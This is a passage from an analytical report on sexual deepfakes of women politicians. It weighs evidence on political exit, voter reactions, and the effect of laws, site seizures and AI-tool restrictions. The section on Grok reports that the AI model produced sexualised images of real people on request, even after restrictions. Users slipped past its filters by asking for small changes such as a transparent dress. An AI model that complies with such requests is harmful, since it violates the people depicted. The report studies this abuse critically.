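HateAid's figure of 22 per cent comes closest to addressing whether women leave politics. But it applies only to women who had already experienced digital violence, a term that also covers insults and threats. Shultz and colleagues don't give the sample size, date or wording of the question. They also give no figure for men, so readers can't tell how far women's greater exposure to sexual abuse explains the 22 per cent.

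The UN Women study is more useful because it recorded different kinds of abuse. About 38 of the 640 women, or 6 per cent, had experienced deepfakes or manipulated imagery, while about 260 had censored themselves on social media. Even if all 38 were among those 260, about 85 per cent of the women who censored themselves had not reported such imagery of themselves.

Deepfakes could still be a cause, since a woman may stop posting pictures because of what happened to a colleague. The headline of Martínez Collado's article quotes someone who calls the abuse a way of "disciplining" all women. But the survey asked about avoiding abuse of any kind, and women who face rape threats or stalking have other reasons to keep quiet. Davies also describes the women in the study as journalists, activists and human rights defenders, so the results may not apply to politicians.

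The 42 per cent in the IPU survey represents just 23 women. All were sitting members of parliament, and some sounded resigned to the abuse. One told the researchers, "You have to get used to it." This suggests that women can suffer a great deal of abuse and remain in politics, but a survey of sitting members would miss any women whom abuse had driven out.

About one in ten respondents to the survey of girls and young women, some of whom might stand for office one day, had censored themselves after harassment over their political opinions. Stephan also cites a study that found strong evidence from Kenya and Colombia that online harassment and threats made politically active women less willing to express political views online. Together with the UN Women figures, this is fairly good evidence that online abuse makes women speak less, though speaking less online is much less drastic than giving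 up a seat.

### How voters react

Sexual deepfakes could also push women out by costing them votes. The most direct test is *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, a preregistered experiment (the researchers set out their plan before collecting data). They showed 1,904 people in the United States a mock social media feed containing an explicit, private or neutral image of a fictitious politician, who was a man for some participants and a woman for others.

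People who saw the explicit image liked the politician less, thought the politician less trustworthy, competent and suited to leadership, and were less willing to vote for them. The researchers call these drops significant, meaning chance is unlikely to explain them. With this many participants, even a drop of about a tenth of a standard deviation could be significant, and a drop that small would decide only very close elections.

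The researchers had expected women to suffer more, but the male politician lost more support. One possible reason is that viewers see a woman in such a picture as a victim. In a preregistered experiment, psychologist Asia Eaton and colleagues showed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sexual deepfakes that differed only in the victim's sex and race (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*). Participants rated women as more harmed than men by both the creation and the sharing, as Eaton explains in Briefly's *When Deepfakes Harm, Some Victims Are Taken Less Seriously*. Such sympathy might reduce the loss of votes, though neither experiment tested the connection.

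The result for men may not hold elsewhere either. The Loop's *Do scandals carry different electoral costs for male and female candidates* summarises research on real and hypothetical scandals. In one British study, voters punished men more heavily for sexual harassment, while in Mexico women faced harsher penalties.

Even if each man loses more support from a fake, women as a group probably lose much more, because they are exposed far more often. In the national parliaments, women's odds of exposure were 33 times men's. If a man lost twice as many votes from a fake as a woman did, the average loss would still be about 16 times higher among women, provided that the gap in actual images is as large as the gap in exposure.

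Other experiments used different kinds of fake:

- Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake stories of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal on 2,085 people. Fake videos substantially damaged an innocent politician's reputation and lowered voting intentions, whether or not Dan had made them with AI. Text-only fakes did not.
- PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a week-long experiment in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. A non-sexual deepfake hurt a politician's reputation even among viewers who suspected it was fake.
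- WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports on two experiments with 5,724 people in 2020. A deepfake video of a made-up, non-sexual scandal was about as deceptive as the same kind of story in other formats.

These studies show fairly clearly that a fake can damage a politician, but it is less clear that AI makes the damage worse. Crude editing was as effective as AI in Dan's experiment, and Zalishchuk's experience in 2014 also suggests that a fake can do harm without AI. AI mainly makes such images easier to produce in large numbers.

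Dan also found that journalistic fact checks reduce the damage, which is a reason for someone in Hunter's position to respond quickly. But participants in an experiment like this have already seen the fake. In a real campaign, a public denial also reaches voters who hadn't heard of the video, and some of them will look for it.

Party loyalty probably limits the effect of sexual deepfakes on votes. Durham University's *Study finds women politicians are judged more harshly than men* (2025) describes a simulated election to the US Congress with invented candidates and scandals. A scandal had minimal impact on voters when the candidate's policies matched the party's. Loyalty could work the same way with sexual deepfakes, which were not among the scandals tested.

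In European elections, voters choose between party lists, and in several countries, including Germany and France, they cannot change the order of the names. A German MEP's future depends mostly on the people who draw up the party's list. They might drop a woman because they see a deepfake of her as a liability, or stand by her out of solidarity. None of these experiments tested party selectors.

### Women who might have stood

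In the experiment with the fictitious politician, the researchers also tested whether seeing an explicit deepfake made people less interested in a political career, and found no evidence that it did. This is the most direct test so far of the claim that the images discourage women from entering politics, and its result is weak evidence against that claim.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the researchers divided the participants evenly among the three kinds of image, they had a good chance of detecting a fall in ambition of about 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 44th. Among women alone, probably about half the sample, the fall would have had to be about 0.22 to be as likely to be detected. Most adults also have no plans to run for office, so their ambition had little room to fall. A town councillor thinking about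 running for parliament might react more strongly, especially if the picture showed someone she knew.

Potential candidates may also respond to how large they believe the risk is. Someone who reads that one in six women MEPs has appeared in deepfake pornography will think the risk is nearly six times the share for whom researchers found a live image. If fear discourages women from standing, exaggerated headlines could discourage more of them.

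### From considering to leaving

Asking women whether they have considered leaving politics cannot show how many left, because people often think about quitting a stressful job and then stay. Surveys of serving politicians also exclude those who have already left and those who never stood. The 22 per cent figure could therefore overstate how many women left, or leave out those who suffered most.

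There is little information on women actually leaving politics because of sexual deepfakes. Several women in the British parliament stood down before the 2019 election, and some explicitly blamed abuse and intimidation, according to Stephan. That was before today's nudifiers existed, and the abuse took many forms. Politicians usually have more than one reason for leaving, and may emphasise the one they think the public should hear.

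Comparing exposed women with other women might seem like a simple solution. But exposed women in the national parliaments were more likely to hold senior posts, and senior politicians may leave at different rates for unrelated reasons. Suppose that 10 per cent of senior women and 20 per cent of backbenchers leave at each election, and that deepfakes have no effect:

- Of 100 exposed women, 60 are senior and 40 are backbenchers. Six and eight of them leave, which is 14 per cent.
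- Of 1,000 other women, 200 are senior and 800 are backbenchers. Twenty and 160 of them leave, which is 18 per cent.

Exposed women would appear more likely to stay. Even if deepfakes then raised their departure rate by a quarter, to 17.5 per cent, the comparison would not show the effect. Researchers would have to compare women of similar rank, and probably of similar age and fame.

They would also need to know which women had found out, since an MEP who doesn't know about a gateway page or an old search result under her name cannot leave politics because of it.

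### Images the victim never sees

Dean Fido, a forensic psychologist, told Döll that many victims do not know the images exist. A fake can still harm a woman who never sees it, because the loss of support in the experiments depended on what voters had seen. It could also affect how colleagues treat her or whether her party selects her again, and she would have no chance to respond.

If only the person who made a sexual deepfake has seen it, it has not damaged the reputation of the woman depicted, and the objection must be to the use of her likeness itself. *Deepfakes and Democracy*, an article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, notes that philosophers have described many moral harms from deepfakes, including sexual objectification, and treats the alleged threat to democracy as a separate matter. A government could therefore ban the private creation of sexual deepfakes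 because they wrong the person depicted, even if they had no effect on the number of women in parliament.

Private fakes do not always stay secret. Stephan reports that at least 16 Australian civil servants learned that a colleague had made sexual deepfakes of them, though police had no evidence that he had shared any. The Markup reported that Nina Jankowicz, an American disinformation researcher, found out about sexual deepfakes of herself in 2023 through a Google Alert, which emails people when a new page mentions their name.

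A search result with no image behind it could cause a similar shock, because the woman may not know whether a picture ever existed. Its effect on voters is harder to judge. Dan's text-only fakes did little damage, which suggests a bare listing would do less harm than an image. But a listing differs from a written story about a scandal, and it may prompt people to imagine or look for the picture. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing voters search results with and without such a listing.

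### What would settle the question

Campaigners claim more than the evidence supports. Sexual deepfakes have caused women in politics serious distress and contributed to at least one departure, and they can reduce support for a politician. They plausibly also discourage some women from standing or staying, particularly in local politics, but nobody has shown that they reduce the number of women who do so. Supporters of the ban can justify protecting the women depicted without that evidence, but they would need it to justify measures whose drawbacks could be outweighed only by preventing a wider harm to democracy.

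Following the same politicians over several elections would give better evidence on whether deepfakes drive women out of politics. Researchers would record which women had sexual deepfakes online, when each woman learned of hers and whether she stood again, and compare them with similar colleagues. Because posts and speeches are public, researchers could also check whether each woman posted or spoke less after she found out.

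One parliament would not provide enough data. If a fifth of women normally leave at an election, comparing the 138 exposed women in the September audit with the other 1,750 or so would reliably detect only a rise in departures of at least about ten percentage points. For the 38 cases with live images, the rise would have to be almost 20 points. A smaller effect could still matter a great deal, so researchers would need to pool data from many countries and years, including from local councils.

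To study women who never stand for office, researchers would have to start before candidates are nominated. Parties could ask all the men and women who turn down a candidacy for their reasons, in confidence. Researchers could also give randomly chosen councillors accurate information about the risk of sexual deepfakes and see how many later apply for a seat. That experiment could discourage women from standing, so an ethics committee might reasonably insist that researchers also tell participants what help is available.

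## Whether any measure has reduced exposure so far

In the September audit of national parliaments, Shultz found that countries with laws specifically on deepfakes did not have lower exposure than other countries, which he summarised as "Legislation ≠ protection". This is the result people quote most often on whether government measures have reduced exposure.

This is weak evidence that such laws fail, mainly because the laws don't forbid most of what he counted. Of the 147 exposed legislators, 109 had no live fake image but appeared on gateway pages, in forum posts or in leftover search records, some of which probably date from before the laws. Italy's and France's offences cover only spreading or showing a fake, so even perfect enforcement would not remove gateway pages.

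The laws are also new. Italy's was nine months old when Shultz ran his search, and France's was a little over two years old. A law's effect depends on where the offender lives, but the audit sorted cases by the politician's country. French law will probably not deter someone in Brazil who makes a fake of a French deputy and posts it on a site in a third country, even though anyone in France can see it.

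High exposure may also lead countries to pass laws. Giorgia Meloni sued two men over explicit deepfakes before Italy created its deepfake offence. If countries with an unusually bad problem legislate sooner, a law could reduce their exposure to the average, and a comparison at a single date would show no difference between them and countries without a law.

Few countries have deepfake laws, so comparing them with the rest would reveal only a large effect. Suppose that 30 per cent (an invented figure) of the roughly 1,890 women in the audit were in countries with such a law. With about 7 per cent of women exposed overall, the comparison would reliably detect an effect only if the law cut exposure by about half. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it treats each woman as a separate test of the law, when the comparison is between a handful of countries and the rest.

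Shultz reads the result as an "enforcement gap rather than a policy failure". That is plausible, since prosecutions have been rare. But his model included only whether a country had a law, not how many cases its police investigated. The result would look the same if the laws were well enforced but ineffective, or if they had a modest effect that the audit was too small to detect.

### Four closures

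Closures of individual sites offer a more direct test, because researchers can look at what happened before and after a known date.

| What closed | When | Who acted | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes | May 2025 | An unidentified service provider | None known |
| 4chan's "Adult Requests" board | May 2026 | Apparently 4chan itself | None known |
| CFAKE and a sister site | June 2026 | US federal authorities, with Italian and French help | A warrant under the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
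| 12 sites selling deepfakes | September 2026 | Manhattan District Attorney | A court order under New York's law on intimate images |

### After MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes. Its users could watch videos and buy and sell custom ones, according to the CBS News report *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. According to its closing notice, the site shut down because it had lost data and a "critical service provider" had withdrawn. In *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, 404 Media said it did not know why this had happened.

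A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) treated the vote and the closure as one event and measured activity on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They did not name two of the forums, to avoid sending them visitors.

To estimate what would have happened without the event, they used a method called synthetic control. For each forum, they built a weighted mix of its other pornography sections that closely tracked the deepfake section before the event. They then calculated the gap in each later week:

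gap = posts in the deepfake section − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are positive and add up to one. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the one affected, and ranked the results by how sharply each section departed from its own mix.

| Section | Average weekly gap in posts | Rank |
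|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Activity rose well above the estimate in three of the five sections, and the changes in the other two could easily be due to chance. On the 4chan board, 86 per cent of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for a sexual deepfake. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event mostly moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it.

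After Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, many members similarly moved to MrDeepFakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). But many of Website A's extra contributors in 2025 probably didn't come from MrDeepFakes. Website A gained an average of 111 extra newly active contributors a week for 23 weeks, or about 2,560 in total, while MrDeepFakes had 1,880 contributors in its entire history. The comparison is inexact because some of the newcomers may have only watched videos on MrDeepFakes, and the total counts people twice if they stopped posting for two months and then came back.

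Growth on Website A also began in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the new law or reacted to British rules that took effect that month. Better AI tools could also have caused the growth. The method would not correct for this, because they increase the supply of deepfakes more than that of other pornography.

The study is good evidence that the closure did not stop the trade, but much weaker evidence that the closure caused the trade to grow elsewhere. It does not test the 48-hour removal duty, which took effect a year later. The researchers found no sign that the three forums were taking anything down.

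The trade was still active later in 2025. Butler (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed about 282,000 comments on 4chan and 78,000 Reddit posts from June to November 2025. The 4chan comments included 156 files for adapting AI models to the likenesses of 141 female celebrities, and the Reddit posts linked to 54 nudifiers. Without the same count from before May, these numbers can't show whether sharing had increased.

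### The seizures of 2026

The deepfake site CFAKE held about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people and had four million views a month, according to CyberMaterial's *US France Seize Deepfake Sites Operators*. The women depicted included legislators and heads of state. Italian police alerted U.S. authorities, who gathered evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. French police arrested a man in Nice. The domain seizure was the first for violating the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in its announcement *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

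The Manhattan case began with one woman's complaint. Prosecutors then seized 12 domains that carried fakes of about 1,200 people, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2026) announced in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*. To take down the sites, they relied on a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year, and they had charged nobody at the time, Lane (2026) reported in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*.

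Shultz mentions only eight of the 12 seized domains, perhaps because the other four were not on his list or had produced no hits. He writes that seizing the eight eliminated the exposure of 19 national legislators, or 13 per cent of everyone he had counted. This is the largest reduction anyone has attributed to a single measure. However, he describes no second search, so he probably calculated the figure from the July results. It would then show how many politicians had appeared only on those sites, but not whether the same images had since been posted elsewhere.

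The search for MEPs provides a partial check. Shultz and colleagues ran it in late September, more than three months after the CFAKE seizure and about two weeks after the Manhattan one. They found search records from removed domains for 26 MEPs, but only eight MEPs had a live fake on any of the 200 sites, so at least 18 of the 26 had none. If the images from the closed sites had quickly reappeared under the same names on other sites on the list, the live count should have been higher.

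This is probably the best evidence so far that any measure has reduced the number of politicians with fakes on public websites, but it is indirect. Nobody knows how many of the 26 ever had a fake on the closed sites. A new site would not have been on the researchers' list, and Google may not have indexed it within two weeks. The Manhattan prosecutors say they will keep watching for the sites to return under other domains. Publishing what they find would be an easy way to show how long the benefit lasts.

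Research on another illegal trade suggests that some of any reduction could last. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined two waves of domain seizures against services that knock websites offline for a fee. After the first wave, visits to the seized addresses fell by 80 to 90 per cent. Operators revived many of the services under new domains, but these never attracted as many visitors as the originals. The second wave cut traffic to the revived sites by 70 per cent, but traffic recovered after two weeks. Operators and customers may have learned from the first wave how to cope with the second. If deepfake sites behave similarly, the first seizures could reduce visits more, and for longer, than later ones.

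### The closed request board on 4chan

In May 2026, 4chan abruptly closed the board where people had asked strangers to make fakes. The American removal duty took effect that month, and Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) was still open in late April. Either might have prompted the closure, but nobody has shown a link.

*4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, an analysis by Open Measures with the American Sunlight Project, followed discussion on 4chan's technology board. Between 20 May and 8 September, more than 36,000 posts there contained at least one of 41 terms about AI image-making. The number of posts rose in late June and spiked in early August. Some users shared guides to running image tools on their own computers, and others replied that they wanted to make sexual images.

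The search terms also caught many harmless discussions, and the published charts begin on 20 May, so they don't show how common such posts were while the request board was open. The analysis supports only the narrower conclusion that some people responded by learning to make fakes themselves. Others may have given up or turned to a commercial nudifier.

Both Agora briefs suggest that the trade is going underground. If so, the audits will record fewer live images even if people make just as many. That would still help politicians somewhat, because voters and employers would be less likely to come across the pictures, but it would do little for a woman whose colleague makes fakes of her at home. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that most requests on the 4chan board seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Any benefit from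 closing the board would therefore go mostly to women whom the audits of politicians do not cover.

### Limits on AI tools

After the scandal, X restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026 and put image generation behind a paid tier. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, then collected about two million of Grok's public conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely cases of abuse. One researcher checked all the flagged conversations and confirmed that in 1,526 of them a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had supplied it.

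That is 3 per cent of the conversations with images, compared with the 65 per cent of images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had classed as sexualised during the scandal. Abuse probably declined, but not necessarily by that much, because the earlier figure was based on the images alone, while the later one counts only public conversations with an explicit request. Nobody has applied the same method to both periods.

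The restrictions did not end the abuse, which continued throughout the five weeks. Users often asked for small changes, such as opening a shirt or making a dress transparent, that a filter for words like "naked" would miss. Only 5 per cent of the confirmed cases involved replacing clothes with swimwear, the kind of request that had caused much of the outrage. X's filters may have caught those requests while missing others.

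Fontana and colleagues traced the confirmed cases to 839 users. The 170 repeat offenders accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active users for 20 per cent. Suspending the repeat offenders' accounts might achieve a lot if they stayed suspended, but Lejla Podgoršek of AlgorithmWatch told Ornelas that some accounts reported for making deepfakes with Grok had disappeared and later come back.

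Restrictions on downloadable models have had a similarly partial effect. Civitai, a website for sharing AI models, banned models of real people in 2025. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that journalists later found users had moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the other big public library of models. Before the ban, *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted almost 35,000 such models, most of them on Civitai. If the two counts are comparable, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. The rest became harder to find, but people had already downloaded the models nearly 15 million times, and those copies still work.

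The San Francisco City Attorney's Office reported in *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* that, by June 2025, the city's lawsuit had left ten of the most-visited nudifier sites offline or inaccessible in California. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 such sites in March 2026, and nine of the ten most-visited were still accessible from Germany and Italy on the first day of the EU ban.

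### A study that could tell the remedies apart

The audits can't show whether the EU ban is working, because each covers a single date and the lists of sites and codes changed between them. A better study would check the same names, sites and codes every month, before and after 2 December 2026. It would also report live images separately from gateway pages and leftover records, because each measure should affect different types of result first.

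| Measure | What should change first | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nudifiers | Working links on gateway pages, and the number of new fakes | Images already online |
| Criminal penalties | New fakes by people living in that country | Gateway pages |
| 48-hour removal | The time an image stays up after a report | Images nobody has reported |
| Seizing sites | Live images on those sites | Copies elsewhere |
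| Automatic de-indexing | Leftover records from seized sites | Live images on other sites |

If new fakes became rarer while old ones stayed up, for example, the ban would be a more likely cause than faster removal.

If researchers track a fixed list of sites, the count will tend to fall as some sites close, even if all the content moves to new addresses. They would need a second list of newly discovered sites, with separate results. They should also visit known pages directly, since a change in Google's index could otherwise look like a change in the amount of abuse.

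The study would need a comparison group of politicians outside the EU, in countries where no similar law took effect that winter. Suppose the number of people with live images fell from 400 to 280 in the EU and from 400 to 320 in the comparison group. The EU's number fell by 30 per cent, but the general trend alone would have brought it down to 320. The ban could account only for the further drop from 320 to 280, which is an eighth.

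Even this comparison could understate the ban's effect, because if a nudifier shuts down completely, women in both groups benefit. If it only blocks visitors from the EU, people elsewhere can still make fakes of MEPs, since the ban depends on where a tool is available, regardless of where the woman pictured lives. Testing each month whether the tools are accessible from inside and outside the EU would help distinguish these cases.

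The July and September searches provide a rough baseline for the EU. Nobody appears to have run a matching search outside the EU, and it is now too late to run one before 2 December. But the Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and no authority has yet announced a fine under the ban. A search of both groups this December would therefore still come before most of the enforcement, though it would miss any effect from operators who withdrew early.

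### Why eight cases are too few

Researchers could repeat the search for MEPs next year, but the number with live images is too small to reveal a modest improvement. If the ban had no effect and the number varied by chance around an average of eight, following a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare events), a later search would still find six or fewer 31 per cent of the time. A fall from eight to six, or 25 per cent, would therefore be weak evidence that the ban had worked.

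By the usual standard of evidence, the count would have to fall from eight to three or fewer to show a real decline. If the ban cut the average by a quarter, to six, a single search would find a count that low only about 15 per cent of the time. Even if the ban halved the average, a single search would probably still find more than three. These figures assume that the true average before the ban was eight, but that number comes from one search. Allowing for that uncertainty, the count would have to fall to one.

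Many of the same images will remain online from one search to the next, so the count will be steadier than this model assumes. It will also be less useful for judging the ban, which does not remove old images. Counting new images would be a better measure, but with only 277 women MEPs, there may be very few in a year.

Adding the 38 live cases from the national parliaments would bring the total to 46, enough to detect a fall of about half. To detect a fall of a quarter reliably, researchers would need about 220 people with live images at the start. If 2 per cent of women politicians have live images, as in the national audit, researchers would have to search the names of about 11,000 women. The EU's national parliaments and the European Parliament together have little more than 2,000 women, so most of the names would have to come from regional parliaments and local councils.
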